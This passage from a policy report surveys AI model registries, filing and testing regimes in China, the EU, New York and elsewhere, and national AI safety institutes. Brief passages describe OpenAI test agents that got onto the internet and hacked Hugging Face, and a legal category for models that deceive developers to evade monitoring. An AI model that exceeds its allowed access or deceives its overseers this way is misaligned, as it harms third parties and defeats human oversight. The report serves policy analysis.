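The tests mainly measure whether a model produces forbidden content, with much of the focus on political content. The first two groups contain 17 of the 31 risks, and the questions that a model should refuse need to cover only those 17. Convergence Analysis judged in 2024 that China's registry was mainly a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social aims. CSET's translators noted in their introduction to a draft companion standard on training data, *Safety Specifications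 for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, that the draft's definition of safety included censoring criticism of Party rule.

Other parts of the test would be uncontroversial elsewhere. Developers in many countries filter out terrorist propaganda and face complaints about privacy and discrimination. Whatever the purpose of the political rules, the rules on personal data give Chinese users some real protection.

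The standard barely covers dangerous abilities. Its list of 31 risks does not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons. A company could include a test question about making a pathogen under terrorism or national security, but the standard does not require one. The cybersecurity provisions mostly protect the model and its data from attackers by requiring the developer to watch for malicious inputs, look for hidden backdoors and audit its code. None of the tests measures how far the model can get in breaking into a network when given software tools. China's AI safety research bodies may run such tests, but the standard does not make their results a condition for passing.

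The Interim Measures exempt internal use and do not mention the publication of weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the weekly bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026) from the Chinese research centre 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. The filing rules cover a chatbot that Moonshot offers to the mainland public, but not someone abroad who downloads the weights and changes the model so that it no longer refuses requests.

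### The count and the changes of 2026

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing and 955 apps or functions had completed local registration, according to the CAC's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. National filings therefore rose by 497 in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Local registrations rose faster, by 520 in the same ten months compared with 330 in 2025, which suggests that much of the growth comes from companies building on models already on the list.

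These totals do not measure how many models China has or how many companies make them, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. Xiaomi, for instance, filed one phone service in July and another in September.

The phone filings added a type of service that can work without connecting to the company's computers. The standard requires such services to have a security module on the device that screens output with keywords and keeps safety logs. The phone must be able to upload the logs when online or let someone export them.

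China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft covered services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public, according to Global Times' *China’s cyberspace authority releases draft measures to regulate anthropomorphic AI interaction services*. The final rules provide for security assessments and algorithm filing, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *中國發布AI擬人化管理辦法 明令不得危害國家安全*. One human-like AI service was among the 133 services that completed national filing in September and October.

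Broader changes were still in preparation. In July the CAC proposed expanding China's basic internet rules from 27 articles to 94, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026). The same month, Chinese officials promised to speed up work on a general AI law, and the national standards agency approved a project to develop a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The agent standard could bring the tests closer to measuring what a model can do, rather than what it writes, but that depends on the text, which the drafters had yet to produce.

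### Registration or licence?

On paper, China has a registration system. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), an entry in a database of digital regulation, classifies the filing duty as a "business registration requirement". Under the 2022 rules, a company can file an algorithm after launch, and officials can refuse a filing only if the paperwork is incomplete. The Interim Measures cover permits in a separate article, which applies where another law requires one.

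Article 6 of the April 2023 draft (AGORA, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*) would have required companies to submit a security assessment to the CAC before offering a product to the public. The final text still requires an assessment but no longer explicitly requires companies to submit it before launch.

Apple's experience suggests that the filing works more like a licence. Apple announced Apple Intelligence in 2024 but could not offer it in mainland China, and 聯合新聞網 reported that the company repeatedly said the date depended on regulatory approval. Another of the site's articles, *陸版蘋果AI上線 快了*, described the filing as possibly the most important regulatory hurdle and reported that even after clearing it, Apple still had to complete a security assessment and adapt some features. Apple is only one company, and the wait for a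 filing may not explain the whole delay, because Apple was also bringing in models from Baidu and Alibaba to comply with Chinese rules.

Enforcement makes it hard to treat filing as a formality. Officials can suspend a generative service for serious violations and have foreign services that break the rules blocked. The fine for failing to file an algorithm, or for filing false documents, is at most 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), a small sum for a large company. Officials also enforce the rules through the platforms where people find AI products. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of 2025, reports that Shanghai's cyberspace office had 15 platforms remove unfiled and otherwise illegal AI products. By June 2025, platforms under its direction had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents.

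The first phase of a national campaign in 2026 dealt with over 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所. That is more than six times the 2,200 entries on the national and local lists in October, although products could also break the rules in ways other than missing registration.

An app built on a filed model goes through a local procedure that looks like ordinary registration. The CAC comes close to licensing large new consumer services, because a company that launches one without a filing risks losing access to the market. The 90 percent pass mark is public, but neither the 2022 rules nor the Interim Measures require the CAC to accept a generative service that reaches it.

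## What do governments outside China register?

Most registers outside China list something other than frontier models. The European Union is preparing a database of AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, and New York State registers the companies that build the largest models. The nearest thing to a public register of the models themselves is a list that the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish, but the Commission does not appear to have done so yet.

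### The EU database of high-risk systems

The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a product built from a model. Article 71 requires the Commission to run a database of high-risk systems, and Article 49 sets out who must register them. The database covers systems meant for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking, policing and border control.

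A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would have to register itself and the software before putting it on the market. The entry would include the software's purpose, a short description of the data and logic it uses, the EU countries where it is on sale and instructions for users. A public authority that wants to use a high-risk system has to register too.

Anyone will be able to search most of the database, so it will be far more open than the registry McKernon and colleagues designed. But police, migration and border systems, which people are least able to avoid, go into a section that only officials can read. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, go on national registers instead.

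The database will contain little information about frontier models. Ten companies could build hiring software on the same model and file ten entries without the model's developer filing any. The form covers a system's purpose but has no field for training compute or dangerous abilities. The Act deals with general-purpose models separately.

Companies were due to start following the high-risk rules on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU published the regulation on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect on 27 July, the date of Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates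 high risk AI system rules*. The database depends on the December 2027 date because Article 49 covers the uses in Annex III, and not, for instance, AI that counts as high-risk because it is a safety part of a lift. Until then, companies have no legal duty to treat their systems as high-risk, so the database will contain little.

The Commission also proposed deleting one of the more useful duties. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even though it serves a use in Annex III. The system might do only a narrow procedural task, such as putting job applications into a standard format. The provider still has to register it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing on the negotiations, Parliament and the member states reinstated this duty with simpler entries. Without it, a company could exempt itself and officials would have no easy way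 to find out. A regulator will be able to look up all the hiring tools whose makers claim an exemption, although an entry does not prove that the exemption is justified.

### The EU list of models with systemic risk

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these abilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

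Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission. The deadline is two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will, according to the Act's Recital 112, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. Developers allocate compute in advance, so the two weeks can begin before training ends. The EU could therefore hear of a model months before the public does, and earlier than under the 2024 design. Article 52 does not require the developer to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

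A developer can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as its number of users or test results. This power could cover a model like DeepSeek's R1, but officials would have to hear about the model from someone else, since developers have no duty to notify them of models below the threshold.

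Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no date for the first list and does not specify what details to include about each model. By December 2026, sixteen months after the duty to notify took effect, there was no sign of a published list. Without it, outsiders cannot tell which developers have notified the Commission, or whether any has persuaded it that the presumption of systemic risk should not apply to their model.

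In the EU, most of the information that the 2024 design would put in a registry stays with the developer. Developers of models with systemic risk must keep technical documentation of the parameter count, training data and training compute, and give it to the EU AI Office on request. A thief would therefore find less in the Commission's files than in a full registry, but officials must request documents from each developer before they can compare models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply with such requests and to demand access to models (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

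### New York's register of developers

Large developers must register with New York State by 1 January 2027, when its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the act in December 2025, but wrote in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that met her concerns by aligning the act with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

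The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires a company to register if it meets two conditions. The company must have trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. It and its affiliates must also have had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, from AI or anything else. A company based elsewhere has to register if it develops, deploys or operates such a model even partly in New York. The act exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

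A start-up with little revenue does not have to register, even if it develops a model of that size. It still has to report serious incidents, so the state could receive a report about a company that is not on its list. The act's main penalty clause applies only to large developers, so there is no obvious fine if the start-up fails to report. A company that first passes $500 million during 2027 does not have to register until 2028.

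New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, which is Section 1428 of the law, sets out what the company must file:

- every name under which it does business
- the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices
- its major owners
- three people whom officials can contact

A private company must name everyone who holds at least 5 percent of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only holders of 50 percent or more, and most such companies have none. The state will therefore often learn nothing about who owns a publicly traded developer, though large shareholders of these companies already report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

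Section 1428 does not require the company to name any models. Unless the state adds that requirement, a developer could release five models in 2027 without changing its entry. The state could add it without a new law, because the section lets the responsible office decide what else the form must contain.

Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owner or the information in the statement changes materially. The Department of Financial Services also charges large developers proportionate shares of the cost of administering the act, but the law doesn't set an amount or a formula. Only a handful of companies are likely to meet both conditions, so each could pay a sizeable part of the cost.

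The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed statements. It must not publish the contact details, but Section 1428 does not require it to keep the owners' names confidential.

The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, after a hearing, on a company that fails to file or correct a statement. A company that stayed off the register for a year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue at which registration begins.

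Section 1428 opens with a much stronger rule, which forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. It is unclear how the state would enforce this prohibition. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported that a spokesperson declined to give details. If a large developer fails to submit a required document, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A court might count the registration statement as such a document. The drafting leaves room for dispute because the clause on daily penalties refers to a "large frontier model", which the act does not define.

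### What New York learns about the models

The state gets most of its information about models from reports that are separate from the register. Every three months, each large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision or evading its developer's control.

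The department's guidance makes the summaries due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Summaries for the first quarter under the act would therefore be due by 30 April 2027, unless the company and the office agree on a different schedule.

The summaries cover internal models, which the 2024 design leaves out. However, the developer carries out the assessment, chooses the tests and decides what to include in the summary. The act does not require the developer to state how much compute it used or to attach the test results.

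Companies publish facts about released models on their own websites. When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and the results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A researcher could compile a rough register of released models by visiting the website of each company on the state's list. The register would often lack parameter counts, training compute and training data, because the act does not require developers to publish them.

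Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of confirming that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and may not cover a case that supporters of such reporting cite. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model. The agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) uses the case to show that models can be dangerous before their release.

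It is unclear whether the RAISE Act would have required a report. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, so that exception might not apply. Lawyers could still argue over whether the agents had deceived the company and how much the risk had grown.

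Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from New York's freedom of information law. From 2028 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents.

### The office behind the register

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the register. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, only seven weeks before the portal opened. The hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who had led compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

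According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, Gilman started with department staff who had experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI and were already working on the act, and more full-time employees were due to join over the following weeks and months. The attorney general, who brings the larger cases, announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The unit was still hiring then, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

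A few compliance officers can keep a list of companies up to date, but judging whether a developer has understated the risk of its internal models takes different skills. A new state research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT with the companies' safety frameworks.

The RAISE Act also faces opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". Under the act, DIGIT can let developers follow a federal standard for incident reports if it is at least as strict as New York's, provided that they send the state a copy. The act has no similar provision for registration, so developers would have to stay on New York's list even if the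 federal government started its own, unless Congress or a court overrode the state.

### California and sharing between states

California has no register of developers. Its law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large ones also send it summaries of their internal-use assessments. Because developers do not have to register, the office has no official list of companies to check for missing reports.

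California allows 15 days for most incident reports, 12 more than New York. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits.

Under AB 1405, California will also register the people and firms that audit AI systems. The register would be useful to a company or official looking for an auditor, but the state could not use it to find out which models exist.

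Narayan proposes that states share their confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to try this, because DIGIT belongs to a financial regulator and the RAISE Act lets DIGIT send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. A state with no AI law of its own could then learn about a dangerous internal model.

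Confidentiality is harder to guarantee once a report leaves New York. The act exempts shared reports from New York's freedom of information law, but another state's own law would normally decide whether its residents could request a copy. DIGIT may consider trade secrets and security when it decides what to send. Even with a secure platform, DIGIT would need to know how the receiving state would protect a detailed report before sending it.

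### The federal scheme of 2023 to 2025

The US federal government briefly had a reporting scheme that covered models at an earlier stage than any of the state laws do. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful models with possible military uses. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

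The companies had to report their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. The order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP applied until Commerce wrote its own definition, with a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their existence, location and total computing power. Officials could have compared these reports with developers' accounts of their training.

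In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from the leading AI developers. That September, the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports on any training planned for the next six months. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on 20 January 2025.

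The scheme was never a public register. Its supporters in government could not make it last because a president had created it by order, and the next president could end it the same way. New York's register was created by statute, so the legislature would have to repeal that law to end it.

### South Korea, Vietnam and other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, does not create a general register of models. Developers of systems whose training compute reaches 10^26 FLOP must assess and reduce the risks and send the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies with no office in the country must appoint a local representative and tell the ministry who it is. Korean officials therefore receive some of the information a register would hold, but only about the largest systems.

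Vietnam comes closer to registration. Under its Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, providers sort their own systems into high, medium and low risk. They must notify the science ministry before putting a medium-risk or high-risk system into use, and the law provides for a national database of AI systems. As in the EU, the categories depend mainly on how people will use a system, so a frontier model does not necessarily get its own entry. Self-classification also gives providers a reason to choose the lowest category they can defend.

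The Netherlands, Britain and Canada publish registers of the algorithms that their own public bodies use. A Dutch resident, for example, can look up software that helps a city decide whom to inspect for benefit fraud. These registers do not cover developers that sell frontier models to private customers. Japan's 2025 AI law does not require developers to register.

The table sets out the main European and American schemes as they stood in December 2026.

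| Scheme | Who registers or reports | What officials record | What the public can see | Does it come before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk systems | Providers of systems for sensitive uses; public authorities that use them | Provider, purpose, data and logic in brief, countries of sale | Most entries, but not police, migration or border systems | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply on 2 December 2027 |
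| EU list of models with systemic risk | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can add others | The developer's notification and any argument against the classification | A list of models, apparently not yet published | Often, because the two-week deadline can start during training |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP with over $500 million in revenue | Names, addresses, owners and contacts; separate reports on incidents and internal use | A list of registered developers | The company registers before it operates, but a new model needs no entry |
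| California (SB 53 and AB 1405) | Developers report without registering; auditors will register | Incidents and summaries of internal-use risk; auditors | Developers' own published reports; anonymised information about incidents | No |
| US federal scheme (ended January 2025) | Developers training or planning models above 10^26 FLOP; owners of very large clusters | Training plans, control and protection of weights, test results, computing power | Nothing | Yes, while it lasted |

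## Which countries have safety laboratories, and how large are they?

At least ten countries and the European Union have a body that they call an AI safety or security institute, or present as equivalent to one. Only the British and American bodies regularly test leading models before release.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos but kept the model from the public, fearing it could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report. UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. The institutes in Japan, Canada and France had to rely on what Anthropic and its testers chose to share.

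Most figures below for countries other than Britain and the United States date from each body's launch. Some bodies borrow staff from existing organisations and have no separate headcount.

| Body | Began | Parent body | Money | Staff | Tests unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023 | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | £60 million a year planned, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | Yes |
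| CAISSI (US) | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Less than a third of UK AISI's | Yes |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | About €9 million for outside help with evaluations | Over 125 in the whole office in 2025 | Has had the power to demand access since August 2026 |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | | | Little or none |
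| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the host centre | | Little or none |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | | About 30 planned | Little or none |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation ministry | C$50 million over five years | | Little or none |
| France | January 2025 | Prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | | Borrowed from existing bodies | Little or none |
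| India | January 2025 | Electronics and IT ministry | | Mostly in universities | Little or none |
| China | February 2025 | None; an association of research bodies | | Employed by its members | Little or none |
| Australia | Early 2026 | Industry department | A$29.9 million to set it up | | Little or none |

### Guidance, grants and coordination

Japan's institute mostly writes guidance. In 2024 it published one guide to evaluating the safety of AI systems and another on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A bank adding a chatbot to its website can use the guides to plan its own tests. They probably help ordinary Japanese businesses more than a report on an unreleased American model would, but the government learns little from them about what the next frontier model can do.

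South Korea's institute is based in a state electronics laboratory and develops evaluation methods with a consortium of companies and universities. The country's AI Basic Act gives the institute a legal basis, which UK AISI and CAISI lack. Singapore designated an existing university centre as its AI safety institute, and researchers there study how to test models and build safer ones.

Canada's institute mainly funds and directs research. Its budget is C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, which is less than the small American centre receives. Some of the money goes to academics through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. Grants can produce better test methods, but they don't give academics access to closed models before release.

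The French and Indian institutes coordinate existing organisations. France created no new legal entity for its institute, which brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government team that analyses digital platforms. India chose a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small central office distributes research among universities and other partners.

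China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several other research bodies. It gives foreign institutes a contact in China, and some of its members do serious research on the dangerous abilities of AI systems. But the country's internet regulator, not the association, examines public chatbots.

The EU AI Office is unusual because its safety unit sits inside a regulator. Most of the office's staff do other work, such as drafting guidelines and promoting AI in industry. In 2025 the Commission sought contractors to help it evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The office has stronger legal powers than UK AISI but much less experience of examining models.

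The number of "AI safety institutes" is therefore much larger than the number of governments that can examine a new frontier model themselves. A country with no frontier developer may be right to spend its money on guidance and research, since it has little leverage over foreign developers, but it would be a mistake to assume that it can also warn its ministers about a model before release.

### The UK AI Security Institute

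The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, while the New York Times report puts its total staff at roughly 100. An older page on the institute's website gives a figure of just over 30 technical staff, so that group has about tripled since then.

Its budget grew much less smoothly. DSIT (2025), the science and technology department that then ran the institute, planned to spend £66 million on it in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, a cut of 9 percent in cash and more after inflation. The department said the money was enough to maintain current operations, but because models were improving quickly, that would probably have meant testing a smaller share of what mattered.

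The government changed course a year later, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute without specifying the period. If the Treasury spreads it over the three financial years from April 2027, the yearly budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million. The New York Times report puts the institute's total government backing at £360 million. That figure must cover several years, so it can't be compared with the American centre's annual $10 million.

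As well as testing models, UK AISI studies the risk of cyberattacks, whether safeguards work and whether models behave as intended. It also examines whether a model could copy itself, evade human control or sway people's political views. It publishes Inspect, free software that other laboratories and companies can use to run evaluations.

The institute has also raised more than £15 million for outside research. In February 2026 it announced 60 funded projects on alignment, which means making a model reliably do what its developers intend. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that training developed by two of the institute's staff has reached over 400 civil servants. The training matters because officials in other departments have to decide how to act on the institute's findings.

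In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute later called this a "clearer, more focused remit". Its research is still broader than the new name suggests, because it has continued to work on alignment and political persuasion.

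In July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the institute's parent department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The move brought the institute closer to the people who would act on a warning. But Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise departments at random.

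The leadership also changed. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May. By the end of November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were directors, and they wrote to the prime minister in that role (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

### Three names for the American centre

The Biden administration founded the American centre as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department said in its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre remained part of NIST and continued testing models.

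CAISSI's current name follows from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their official documents. For now the two terms have the same legal meaning (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026), so CAISSI's name does not limit it to systems cleverer than people. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, which Congress would have to pass.

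The mission changed more in 2025 than in 2026. The Biden administration set up the original institute largely to help develop technical standards. The tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* fall into several kinds:

- acting as the AI industry's main contact in the federal government, and making voluntary testing agreements with developers
- evaluating abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons
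- assessing foreign models, including any hidden backdoors, and how widely people use them
- helping to write voluntary standards
- opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments

The last task would be odd for a laboratory that only did measurement. The list also leaves out some risks that UK AISI studies, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The listed risks are only examples, so CAISI could still test for others, but its staff would find the cost harder to justify.

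In 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the first such agreements in 2024. The centre also examines Chinese models, including DeepSeek's models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, so the centre did not need Z.ai's consent to assess the model.

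### How small is CAISSI?

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That ratio fits the British plan for 2026/27, which is £60 million, or roughly $80 million.

*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, gives a smaller gap, with UK AISI at almost six times the American funding. The estimates differ mostly because the American centre borrowed $10 million from a federal fund for modernising technology, to be spent over two years, which brings its money for 2026 to about $15 million. The one-sixth figure is the better guide to what the centre can spend this year, though the one-eighth figure better reflects what Congress provides.

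Congress gave the centre $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill to write the centre into law would double this to $20 million. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need close to $100 million a year, and he offered, then withdrew, an amendment for that sum. According to Transformer, a House rule stops this kind of bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million.

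Transformer also notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable, a related model, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none that CAISI did. This suggests that UK AISI found more, but the companies wrote those reports and may have left out findings that CAISI gave them. The same article says CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

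In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, so the centre's own publications no longer help settle the question. The centre has also lost staff, including two directors in 2026, and had no permanent head in November.

### Pay, clearance and computing power

UK AISI pays its technical staff far more than most civil servants earn, but far less than AI companies pay. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice from 2026, offers between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of an ordinary civil service salary and a "technical allowance". At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer also pays 28.97 percent of the base salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year, bringing the total to roughly £167,000.

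An earlier advertisement, reposted by IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist*, offered the same £145,000 total with a base of £68,770. The institute later raised the base by about £5,800 and cut the allowance by the same amount. Its most senior researchers therefore got a somewhat better pension but no increase in total pay, while companies were competing hard for the same people.

Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, according to the New York Times report, and some call their time in government a "tour of duty". Going from $2 million a year to £145,000 (about $195,000) is a pay cut of about 90 percent. People will accept that for a cause, or for access to models they could not study at a university, but few will do so for ten years. A laboratory that relies on short tours therefore has to replace its experts continually.

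Britain's budget would cover many more people at these rates. A hundred technical staff at £110,000 each, in the middle of the range, would cost about £13 million with pensions, roughly a fifth of the £60 million budget. Hiring is therefore limited more by what the institute can offer each person than by how many salaries it can afford. The American centre is limited by both. If each employee cost $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers or contractors. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and that recruiting them for tours of duty requires resources.

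Secondments, in which another employer lends a member of staff, are one way around the pay scale. UK AISI accepts secondees, whose benefits may differ from those of direct employees. A university can lend a biology specialist without her having to resign. However, an expert lent by an AI company may end up testing her own employer's product.

Security clearance further limits whom the institute can hire. All recruits need a criminal record check and basic vetting, and the institute strongly prefers candidates eligible for a counter-terrorism check. The research post on IT Jobs Watch required a higher level of clearance, which normally requires at least two years' residence in Britain. The institute can hire foreigners for some roles, and an American leads its red team.

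Laboratories need computing power as well as people. UK AISI has priority access to national computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. It mostly tests closed models on the developer's computers, using the access the developer provides. The national facilities matter more for open-weight models and for research that no company has offered to host. CAISI works with the Department of Energy, whose laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, but the department also needs them for its own work.

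### New bodies in 2026

Australia opened its institute in 2026, the year after Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, met government leaders there. People could mistake two new British bodies for testing laboratories because of their names. One of them, the AI Biosecurity Lab, will use AI to detect and track biological threats rather than test developers' models. It will receive £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

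The second body, the National Agentic Security Unit, will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go out of control. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) gives its funding as £40 million. UK AISI, by contrast, does much of its work before a model is released. Its testers could still learn a lot from the unit's investigations, because incidents show how agents behave outside tests.

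New York is building a state-level laboratory. In November 2026 Governor Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the state university system. The center will work for DIGIT, the state's AI office, and will also evaluate the safety, security and operation of advanced AI systems.

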